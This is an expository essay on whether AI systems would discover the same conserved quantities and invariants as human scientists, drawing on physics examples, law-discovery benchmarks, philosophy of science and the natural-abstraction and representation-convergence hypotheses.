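# Would AI systems find the same invariants as human scientists, and would that show the invariants are real?

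## What is an invariant, and when have two discoverers found the same one?

An invariant is a quantity or relation that stays the same under a stated set of changes. The distance between two towns stays the same when the map is rotated, and the energy of an isolated system stays the same over time. Much of physics relies on such quantities, and chemists and biologists use others, such as the total mass in a reaction. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems would find the same invariants as human scientists, and what their agreement would prove, depends partly on what counts as finding the same one.

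### Symmetries and conserved quantities

A symmetry is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves the laws of a system the same. Objects have symmetries too, and *Symmetries and Invariances in Classical Physics* (Brading and Castellani, 2007) illustrates the difference with a snowflake and a chair. A snowflake looks the same after a 60-degree turn. A chair does not, but the laws of mechanics that govern it are the same in every direction, so they have a rotational symmetry that the chair lacks. Modern physics deals mostly with symmetries of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) cites a famous early example from Galileo, who claimed in 1632 that passengers in a ship's cabin could not determine by any experiment there, without reference to anything outside, whether the ship was at rest or moving smoothly.

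A conserved quantity is an invariant under the passage of time. Energy is the standard example. In his lecture *Conservation of Energy*, Richard Feynman described it as a quantity that "does not change in the manifold changes which nature undergoes".

The German mathematician Emmy Noether connected the two ideas in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918), where she proved that every continuous symmetry of a system's laws brings a conserved quantity with it. A symmetry is continuous if the change can be as small as one likes, which is true of a rotation but not of a reflection in a mirror. Energy is conserved if the laws do not change over time, momentum if they are the same in every place, and angular momentum if they are the same in every direction (*Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*, 2024). The theorem covers only systems whose equations of motion follow from an "action", a single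 number that physicists compute for a whole path of the system, and only symmetries that leave that number unchanged. Many models in biology have no action, and conservation laws are much harder to find in them.

### A spring in numbers

The state of a weight on a frictionless spring is described by two numbers, its position x and its velocity v. If the mass and stiffness are each one unit, the position changes at the rate v and the velocity at the rate −x. The quantity x² + v², which is twice the system's energy, therefore changes at the rate 2x·v + 2v·(−x) = 0. At (x, v) = (0.6, 0.8), it equals 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. About 0.93 time units later, the weight reaches the end of its swing at (1, 0), and the quantity is still 1.

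The same arithmetic illustrates Noether's theorem. Let the stiffness be k, so that the energy is ½v² + ½kx². If k varies over time, as in a spring that stiffens with age, the energy changes at a rate of ½x² times the rate of change of k, because the other terms cancel. If the spring's law stays the same over time, this remaining term is zero and the energy is conserved.

Suppose a machine studies the spring and returns x⁴ + 2x²v² + v⁴. Textbooks don't give this as the energy of a spring, but it is conserved because it is the square of x² + v², which is conserved. The table follows a small swing and a larger one, and includes x + v as an example of a quantity that the motion does not conserve.

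| Motion | State (x, v) | x² + v² | x⁴ + 2x²v² + v⁴ | x + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small swing | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Small swing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large swing | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Large swing | (2, 0) | 4 | 16 | 2 |

Mebratie, Nather and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* that a system with one conservation law has infinitely many, because any function of conserved quantities is also conserved. A machine may therefore return an unfamiliar formula for a familiar invariant, or just a network that turns x and v into a number. One can check such a network by plotting its output against x² + v² for many states. If the points fall on a single curve that always rises or always falls, the network computes a quantity equivalent to the energy.

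The curve has to always rise or always fall because some functions discard information. For example, a rule that returns 7 for every state is conserved, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between states. Two formulas express the same invariant when you can compute each from the other. They then sort the system's states into the same groups, which for this spring are circles around (0, 0).

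When a system has several invariants, two discoverers can describe the same set with different formulas. For two separate springs, one might list the energy of each, and another might list the sum and difference of the energies. The lists share no entries, but each can be derived from the other. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the number of independent laws as the quantity to measure and the choice of formulas as incidental. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) defines quantities as independent if none of them can be constructed from the others. *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (2023) counts a list as complete if every other conserved quantity that the method can express is a function of those on the list. Two complete lists for the same system must therefore be derivable from each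 other, even if their formulas differ.

A system can have invariants on a small patch of its possible states even if it has none overall. When d numbers describe the state of a system, the flow-box theorem guarantees d − 1 independent conserved quantities near any state in which the system is moving. With friction, for example, every motion of the spring spirals in to rest at (0, 0). A continuous quantity that stayed the same along each spiral would have the same value everywhere as it has at rest, so only useless constants qualify. On a small patch away from the resting point, however, we can give each strand of the spiral its own number, which is conserved as long as the motion stays in the patch. Adriazola and colleagues point out that existing methods learn only from the region that the training data cover, and that their results need not hold beyond it. Two machines that agree on an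 invariant within such a region may have found a quantity that the wider system does not conserve.

### Three grades of agreement

This gives three grades of agreement between discoverers. The lowest is that they make the same predictions. Two forecasters may both correctly predict where the weight will be in a second, though one uses the law of the spring and the other looks up similar cases in a table. Good prediction is weak evidence of a good law. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had fourteen large language models (networks trained on text) propose formulas for 118 scientific problems. They graded each formula separately for its fit to unseen data and for its validity, meaning its respect for known scientific constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also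 the more valid in only 53.6% of comparisons (counting ties in validity as half), close to the 50% expected by chance. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

In a stronger sense, two discoverers have found the same invariant if each one's quantity can be computed from the other's, as in the spring example. The two quantities are then the same up to a change of variables.

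The most demanding grade of agreement requires the same formalism and concepts. Someone who knows that x² + v² is constant for one spring does not yet have the concept of energy, which also covers heat, light and chemical fuel and lets a physicist follow one quantity from a power station to a kettle. Two discoverers can also agree on an invariant but use different formalisms. Human physicists have both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. An AI system could find all the conserved quantities we have and still organise its physics in a way we would find hard to read.

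### How a machine comes to hold a law

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results, puts the sums through a simple function whose graph isn't a straight line, and passes the results to the next layer. To train the network, a programmer feeds it examples and measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the procedure, often millions of times. Nobody writes the law of the spring into the network, so if the trained network contains the law, it is in the weights.

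The "right answer" that a network is trained to give need not be a prediction. Adriazola and colleagues use a network that turns the state of a system into a single number, and the training penalises any change in that number as the system moves. After the network has found one conserved quantity, they alter the penalty so that the next network must find a quantity independent of the first.

A representation is the pattern of internal numbers a trained network uses to encode an input. Given the state (0.6, 0.8), a middle layer might hold fifty numbers, none of which is obviously an energy. Researchers can check whether some simple combination of the fifty tracks x² + v² across many states, and whether two networks encode the same states in similar ways.

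Data alone never determine which pattern a learner finds. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a straight line, and they also lie on the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over another when both fit the data, and every learner has one, including people. It can come from the structure of the network, the training procedure or a designer's explicit choice. The bias is easy to see in the method of Mebratie and colleagues, which searches mainly for conserved quantities that are polynomials (sums of products of the variables) and favours candidates with small coefficients. The basic method would find x² + v² for the spring, but its building blocks would have to change before it could find the exact invariant of the classic predator–prey equations, which contains logarithms.

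Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data. Ordinary regression adjusts the coefficients of a fixed form, such as a straight line, whereas symbolic regression also searches over the form. A common version, described in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025), stores each candidate formula as a tree. For x² + v², a plus sign sits at the top, with x × x on one branch and v × v on the other. The program alters trees at random, swaps branches between them and keeps those that best balance accuracy and length. The preference for short formulas is an inductive bias that scientists share. The choice of available operations, which a person makes, is another. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, warn that allowing too few operations can exclude the right equation, while allowing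 too many lets in complicated formulas that fit the noise. They add that a formula may fit well but have no physical meaning.

Researchers often combine the two techniques by training a network to compute a conserved quantity and then running symbolic regression on the network to get a formula a person can read. Mebratie and colleagues observe that, in the published examples, symbolic regression works well for ratios of polynomials but has trouble with functions such as sines and logarithms when their arguments are complicated.

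### Three things that go by the name of rediscovery

When a machine produces a known law, it may only be repeating a text. To measure how often this is possible, Huang and colleagues gave fourteen models only the input and output variables of each problem, before showing them any data, and asked for the best published formula. All fourteen models supplied it for 11 of the 118 problems, and none did for 46. They then built simulated worlds that obeyed altered versions of the published laws and let the models run experiments there. On the problem built around the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, every model recovered the published form and none recovered the full altered law. Memory does not explain all the models' results, since the strongest model, GPT-6, recovered the complete altered law on 42% of the problems.

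A machine may also fit a law inside a form that its designers supplied. If they tell it that a force falls off as some power of distance and it finds that the power is 2, the data settled the exponent, but the designers had already done most of the physics. BACON, an early discovery program, recovered the forms of well-known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, values it as an account of how part of discovery can run as a search, not for the laws it recovered. Designers can also help in subtler ways than supplying a formula. According to *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), earlier interactive tests typically used standard laws with altered constants and told the machine which variables mattered, so they barely examined the conceptual part of the work.

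The third possibility is that the machine arrives at the law from measurements, without relying on the text or the form. A correct answer alone doesn't show this. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tests models on altered physical laws and counts a discovery only if the law is right and the machine's own record of exploration supports it. Claude Opus 5 scored 16.7% for correct laws and zero for support, and therefore zero for discovery, while GPT-6 Astra scored 19.0% for correct laws and 16.7% for discovery. Even under this strict standard, people still influence the result, because they built the instruments and decided what to record.

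The prediction is that capable AI systems will find the same invariants as human scientists, at least up to a change of variables. One explanation is that the invariants belong to the world, so any sufficiently capable learner that studies the world will find them. The other is that the systems share learning biases with the people who built them, or learn from data that people chose, measured and described.

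## Why expect capable AI systems to find the invariants that human scientists found?

Long before anyone could test the prediction on computers, philosophers and scientists asked whether an intelligence with a different history, usually an alien one, would arrive at our science. Their arguments also apply to AI systems, but aliens would have their own senses, instruments and interests, whereas people choose most of the data and problems for today's AI systems. This makes agreement with human science more likely, but also weaker evidence that the invariants are real.

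### Simple ideas are few

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gave two reasons to think that aliens would share some of our ideas. One is economic. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. The other, which he called sparseness, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives, so any problem-solver that starts its search with simple ideas will find these early.

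Minsky illustrated sparseness with an experiment he did with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down Turing machines, the simple rule-following computers that Alan Turing described in 1936, one by one and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string.

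Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If you want a number system without 4, two plus two must equal something else, say 5, but then 5 becomes an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Once you have repaired everything, you have only renamed the ordinary numbers. Minsky argues that this happens because a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are few small sets of rules, so if you alter the consequences slightly, usually no small set of rules produces the altered version.

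Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings.

The step from arithmetic to physics is also large. The counting machines turned up without any data about the world, but the law of gravity wouldn't. A force that falls with the cube of the distance is about as simple to write down as one that falls with the square, so we need measurements to tell which is right. For physics, then, sparseness supports the claim that, if the world obeys a simple law, learners that try simple formulas first will soon try that law, and it will have few rivals of the same length. Even this depends on what the learner counts as simple. The invariant of the predator–prey equations, for instance, is short only for a learner that has logarithms among its building blocks.

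### Would any successful science contain our results?

In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results". Philosophers still put the question this way. Inevitabilists answer yes and contingentists answer no. The words "at least implicitly" allow for two sciences that use different formulas, as long as the results of one follow from the other.

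Hacking's examples of inevitabilists were physicists. His prototype was Steven Weinberg, according to Kinzel's *State of the field*. Weinberg believed that physics follows the "pull of reality" towards a final theory, whatever culture it starts from. Another example was Sheldon Glashow. Martin's *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) recounts that he expected any alien scientists to have physical laws that match ours part for part.

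The leading contingentist is Andrew Pickering, a former physicist turned historian and sociologist of science. In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), he argued that physics could have been just as successful without quarks. In *Science, Contingency and Ontology* (2009), he explains how. He first compares the world to a crystal that splits along different planes, each of which displays a different pattern. Scientists reach the world through instruments, and different instruments split it along different planes. In particle physics, for example, the "old" and "new" approaches used different machines, tuned to display different phenomena. Pickering then drops the comparison because it leaves out how science develops over time. Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber for detecting particles, assembled one set-up after another, filmed what each did and rebuilt it in response. Chance entered at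 every step, so the process could have gone differently.

In 1856 William Henry Perkin patented a recipe for mauve, a synthetic dye. Pickering concedes that any being anywhere in the universe who mixed the same chemicals would get the same dye. However, he had to give this imaginary being both the chemicals and the aim of making a dye. He thinks there are indefinitely many stable results of this kind, and that the ones a science settles on depend on its history.

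This concession covers much of the work researchers currently give AI systems. If they give a system a table of a weight's positions and velocities and ask it for a conserved quantity, they have supplied both the chemicals and the aim. Pickering could expect the system to return the energy and still be a contingentist. Hacking's own view also fits this case. He thought that scientists' questions are contingent, but that once they have asked a question and nature has supplied an answer, the answer is in some sense inevitable. On a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist), he gave himself a 2.

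Hacking also warned that inevitabilism can become trivial. If a "successful" alternative science must ask our questions, use our instruments and start from our assumptions, it will of course get our results. Similarly, the prediction that AI systems will find our invariants is trivial unless the system decides something for itself, such as which variables to use, which experiments to run or what form the law should take.

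Contingentists have a stronger case where two theories make the same predictions. Martin discusses James Cushing's example of quantum mechanics, in which physicists preferred Niels Bohr's interpretation to David Bohm's. In Bohm's version, hidden variables determine what happens, but this requires instantaneous influence across a distance. Cushing argued that the evidence did not require physicists to choose Bohr's interpretation. A machine could therefore agree with human physicists on every measurement and disagree with them about what exists. The philosopher Léna Soler applies the serious form of contingentism only to such "irreducible" differences. An unfamiliar formula for the energy of a spring would not qualify, because anyone could convert it into the familiar one.

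History provides poor evidence in this dispute because it happened only once. Kinzel argues that either side can reject any amount of historical evidence the other collects. Inevitabilists have told contingentists to "put up or shut up", that is, to produce an alternative science that works as well as ours. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, rejects that demand and recommends judging individual results instead of science as a whole. The answer may be different for energy than for quarks. AI systems suit this case-by-case approach because researchers can train many learners on the same phenomenon from different starting points.

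### When one learner's concepts must translate into another's

Minsky relied on the scarcity of simple ideas. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has proposed a different reason for agreement, the structure of the world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides his proposal into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people use. For example, a room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but someone deciding whether to wear a coat needs only the temperature. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

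A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that there may be useful summaries of the world without there being a unique set of them. The reader takes competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when uniqueness holds. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is not observed directly but is inferred because it explains or summarises observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever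 Bob's is.

The answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions.

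Two observers can have the same concept but express it in different units. For example, Alice watches 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias and counts 703 heads, and Bob watches another 1,000 flips of the same coin and counts 694. Alice writes down the share of heads, 0.703, and Bob writes down the odds, 694 to 306, or about 2.27 to 1. Bob's odds convert to a share of 2.27/3.27 = 0.694. The gap of 0.009 is within the range of chance, since two such batches typically differ by about 0.02.

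The coin's bias satisfies mediation because, once you know the bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. It approximately satisfies redundancy because each batch alone gives a good estimate of it. Other summaries fail one condition or the other. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation, but no one could reconstruct it from the second batch. The side that came up more often is nearly redundant, since both batches usually favour the same side, but it doesn't mediate. Coins that land heads 55% and 90% of the time both favour heads, so the exact count in the first batch still helps to predict the second.

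Wentworth and Lorell calculate how good the approximation is in a version where a single observer, Carol, flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side won, and then does the same again. She initially considers every bias equally likely. After seeing the second batch, she would have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

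The bias is harder to handle exactly, because no finite number of flips can determine all of its decimal places. Alice and Bob will often disagree about the last digit if they round it finely, but if they round it coarsely, the rounded number will leave out some of the information each batch contains about the other. Their translation can only be as good as the best compromise between these errors.

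The exact case can be proved by contradiction. Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, but Bob's does not determine Alice's. Someone who knew only Bob's value could then learn Alice's from either X₁ or X₂. X₁ would therefore help predict X₂ even given Bob's latent, which contradicts mediation. So Bob's latent must determine Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument shows that Alice's determines Bob's, so each can be computed from the other. This is the middle grade of agreement, sameness up to a change of variables.

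Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

### When energy is a natural latent

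We can apply the theorem to conserved quantities by taking X₁ to be the state of a system now and X₂ to be its state later. A conserved quantity always satisfies redundancy because we can compute it from either state, but mediation is harder to satisfy.

The frictionless spring shows why. Suppose we know that x² + v² = 1 and how much time will pass between the two measurements. The present position and velocity then determine the later ones exactly, so they tell us far more than the energy does. The natural latent is the whole state of the spring, and the theorem does not single out energy. Now suppose the second measurement comes after a random delay, equally likely to catch the weight at any stage of its swing. The present state then helps us predict only the size of the swing, which the energy already gives us, so energy satisfies both conditions.

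In a gas, collisions between molecules have the same effect as the random delay. An informal essay, also called *Natural Latents*, uses this example. Chaos quickly wipes out all information about the gas except its average energy, which is therefore the natural latent between the gas's states at different times. Wentworth and Lorell give a spatial version, in which the natural latent is the temperature. Well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium all have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of another.

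The theorem therefore predicts that learners will agree on energy where something scrambles the other details, or where the learners can't keep track of them. A learner that could track every detail would have less need for the concept of energy.

### Does the gas example depend on a human choice?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have a serious objection to the gas example. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists coarse-grain it, which means they divide its continuum of possible microscopic states into cells and count the cells. The motion of the molecules doesn't dictate the cells' size or shape. Yet the entropy of an isolated gas rises only when physicists coarse-grain, because the entropy they compute from the exact probability distribution stays constant as the gas evolves. If the macroscopic description depends on the observer's choice of cells, a different observer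 could choose differently and end up with different "natural" variables.

The best reply is that temperature stays the same when the cells change, and that the definition of a natural latent doesn't mention cells. Halving the volume of every cell doubles the number of cells at each energy, which adds the same constant to the entropy at each energy. Temperature depends only on how quickly entropy changes with energy, so it isn't affected. To find natural latents, one looks for the information that two distant chunks of the gas share, or that an early state shares with a late one. An observer is free to define some other summary, such as whether the number of molecules in the left half of a chunk is odd or even, but the behaviour of the gas makes that summary useless for predicting anything about a distant chunk.

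The reply still leaves some choices open. Each chunk must contain enough molecules to give a precise temperature (three are too few), and the chunks must be far enough apart to be independent once the temperature is known. A learner that tracked a handful of molecules for a billionth of a second would need their positions and velocities, and would have no use for temperature. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't show whether they would choose the same scale.

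I think the objection therefore shows that not every learner would arrive at temperature. It doesn't show that temperature is an arbitrary human invention, because at a given scale the gas determines the answer. This is close to Hacking's position, with the choice of scale as the contingent question. Which scales an AI system examines depends largely on its data, most of which people have supplied so far.

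### What the theorem leaves to observation

The theorem is true as mathematics, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the world and could still be false.

Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation and accounts for the whole connection between them. Many pairs of observations have no such quantity. For example, genes explain the correlation between the heights of parents and their children, but they can't be worked out from a height. In such cases, two learners may make identical predictions using latent variables that can't be translated into each other.

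The agents must also agree in their predictions and have latents that fully explain the connection between the observations. Real learners meet both conditions only approximately. The theorem covers approximate cases, but its guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

An agent may also be able to express a concept without using it. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, but Bob may store it among many other details and never treat it as a unit. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity for passing on information will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

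Several findings are decent evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out the likely meanings. Researchers find structures in neural networks that people can interpret, and they can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. But the babies share a biology, and the networks learned mostly from human text and images, so the evidence is weaker for learners that have little in common. It also concerns everyday concepts more than conserved quantities.

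### Must a capable agent have a model at all?

Wentworth and Lorell begin with agents that already have models. Jonathan Richens and his colleagues have proved two theorems against the idea that a capable AI system could rely on a large collection of habits instead of a model.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which variables influence which others, and how. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best possible ones, the more accurate the model must be.

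Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals requiring many steps. The proof shows how to extract the agent's model of its environment from its choices. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light with some unknown probability. We give the agent 100 presses and let it choose whether to aim for the light coming on more than k times or at most k times. A capable agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it prefers "more than k" for every k up to about 70 and then switches, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7. We can recover a model of the whole environment by repeating this for other actions and outcomes. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead.

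These results suggest that a very general agent would know something about how its world works. They are weaker evidence that it would find our invariants. Both theorems take the variables or states of the environment as given, so they don't show whether an agent would choose the variables we use. A model in this sense can also be just a table of which states follow which. For the spring, a table of the next position and velocity for every current position and velocity would be a good model, even though it doesn't include the energy.

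The energy does follow from such a table, because a system's motion determines which quantities it conserves. In Hacking's terms, the agent's knowledge would "implicitly contain" the invariant. This may be enough for an inevitabilist of Hacking's kind, but it is much less than writing down the law of conservation of energy.

### Why different networks might settle on the same model

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a more direct prediction about neural networks. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2024. The Decoder's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains their argument that networks with different goals and kinds of data develop similar representations, or internal encodings of their inputs, as they grow more capable. Discover's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception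 of Reality* quotes their suggestion that the networks are heading towards "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Researchers have measured similarity between models, and they have separate reasons to expect it. daily.dev's *How major reasoning models converge to the same brain* lists three forces that would drive the convergence: task generality, model capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

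The argument from tasks is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because each new task rules out those that lack information it needs. A network that only has to predict how far the weight on a spring will swing can discard everything except the energy. If it only has to predict when the weight will next pass the centre, it can discard the energy and keep track of the stage of the swing. A network that has to do both needs the equivalent of the full state. This is a reason to expect agreement about what information a network must keep, but not about how it arranges that information. A network that keeps the full state could compute the energy from it, but need not have a part that does.

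A small network may be unable to express the best solution, so two small networks may learn different approximations of it, whereas two large ones could both learn it exactly. But a large network can also express many more bad or eccentric solutions that fit the same data, so extra capacity by itself could make the networks' solutions more varied.

The preference for simplicity is supposed to prevent this. Neural networks tend to find simple patterns that fit their data. Discover reports that Huh and colleagues expect this bias to lead larger models into a smaller space of solutions. Much of their case depends on this step, because the argument from capacity relies on it.

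Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports on the debate. According to a passage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, thinks they are wrong. He is among those who find it more productive to study where representations differ. Isola responds that science looks for universals, and that differences between models explain less than what they have in common. Discover adds that the work deals with language and images, which leaves open whether the reasoning holds for other kinds of data, such as physical measurements.

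A preference for simplicity is also an inductive bias, so both sides of the wider dispute can appeal to it. In the earlier example, three data points fitted both a straight line and a curve. If the curve is the true law, several networks biased toward simple patterns will all fit the line and make the same wrong prediction for the next point. One more measurement would reveal the mistake, but until then the networks' agreement reflects only their shared bias.

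## What would it mean for an invariant to be real structure?

Even if further measurements had confirmed the straight line in the last example, one could still ask whether the line is a real feature of the world or just a convenient summary of the points. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding this, and an invariant can meet one and fail another.

### Invariance as the mark of the objective

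Two hikers on opposite sides of a valley may disagree about whether the church is to the left of the bridge, but they will agree about how far the church is from the bridge. We naturally think of the distance as a feature of the valley, whereas "left" depends partly on where the hiker stands.

The German mathematician Hermann Weyl made this idea precise. Scholz (2015), in *Weyl’s search for a difference between ‘physical’ and ‘mathematical’ automorphisms*, describes a lecture from 1948 or 1949 in which Weyl interpreted objectivity as invariance under a group of automorphisms. An automorphism is a change that preserves the basic relations of a subject. Physicists usually call an automorphism of the laws of physics a symmetry.

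What counts as objective then depends on which changes belong to the group. If you enlarge every figure in a geometry book, all the theorems remain true, so absolute size has no objective meaning in geometry. Size does have one in physics, because the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant fix a standard of length, and nobody can build a hydrogen atom twice the usual size. Weyl thought mathematicians may choose their group fairly freely, but that "the physicist will question Nature to reveal him her true group of automorphisms".

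Weyl's list of symmetries changed several times. In 1918 he proposed a theory whose laws stayed the same when the unit of length varied from place to place, and he gave it up after quantum mechanics arrived. General relativity had also made the group of physical symmetries much larger than anyone had assumed. So a physicist who uses Weyl's definition can test for invariance only under the symmetries known so far.

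The American philosopher Robert Nozick extended the idea to facts in general in his book *Invariances* (2001). One of his examples comes from special relativity. One observer measures two events as 5 years and 3 light years apart. A second observer, who travels from the first event to the second at 60% of the speed of light, measures them as 4 years apart and in the same place. They disagree about the time and the distance, but the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 16 for both (25 − 9 and 16 − 0). Nozick considered such invariant quantities more objective than those that vary, and he ranked conserved quantities as the most objective.

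Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, objected that variation has nothing to do with subjectivity. The 5 years depend on how an observer moves but not on anyone's mind, and any number of people can check them. Energy is conserved and shape isn't, yet the shape of a bottle is an objective fact about it. McGinn accepts the more modest point that nothing in nature makes 32 the right number for the freezing point of water, so whatever changes when we switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius belongs to our system of description.

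McGinn's objection succeeds against invariance as a definition of objectivity, but invariance still helps to separate facts about a system from facts about the system together with a unit or a frame of reference. *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* (Debs and Redhead, 2007) similarly argues that physics can represent the world objectively even though it depends on conventions. Invariance is also too easy to achieve, since even a useless rule that returns 7 for every state of a spring is invariant.

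### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a test that the constant 7 would fail. He printed six frames of 900 dots each. The same program made all six by printing alternating black and white bars and then adding random errors, from very few in one frame to so many in another that the bars disappeared. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only 1% of the dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the nine exceptions takes fewer bits. Each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to number 900 positions, so the list takes 90. If half of the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

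That last clause matters for machines, as a longer example shows. A sequence starts with any twenty binary digits that aren't all zero. Each new digit is 1 if the digits 17 and 20 places back differ, and 0 if they match. (A smaller version, with 3 and 4 in place of 17 and 20, starts with 1000, produces 100010011010111, and then repeats.) The full version runs for 1,048,575 digits before it repeats. About half of the digits are ones, and short strings such as 0110 appear about as often as they would in coin flips, so someone who counted them would conclude that the sequence was random.

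Listing the first million digits takes a million bits, but the rule and the twenty starting digits take fewer than 1,000, even in plain English. The pattern would have been there even if nobody had ever thought of looking 17 and 20 places back. It is also an invariant, because wherever you are in the sequence after the first twenty digits, the sum of a digit and the digits 17 and 20 places before it is even.

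Several real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion. Critics reply that any data set can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so if one of these patterns is real, they all are. Requiring a pattern to compress the data rules out many of them, because listing the exceptions usually takes more space than the pattern saves. But more than one pattern still meets this requirement, and some of those are accidents. A run of thirty heads at the start of a series of coin flips makes the series slightly compressible but doesn't help predict the next flip.

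The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They required, roughly, that a real pattern be projectible, meaning it supports predictions about cases beyond those in which it was found, and that no other real pattern provide the same information more efficiently. The run of heads fails the first condition. Squaring the usual formula for a spring's energy adds no information, so the result doesn't count as a second pattern. Ladyman and Ross let any physically possible observer make the predictions, so human abilities don't determine what is real.

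Others have changed the test itself. Martínez derives a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) focuses on the interpretation rather than the data. It requires that a short program be able to read the pattern off the physical system, because with a long enough code book one can find Hamlet in a box of gravel. Similarly, if researchers need an elaborate decoder to find energy inside a neural network, the decoder may be computing the energy rather than reading it from the network.

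### Relations that outlive a theory

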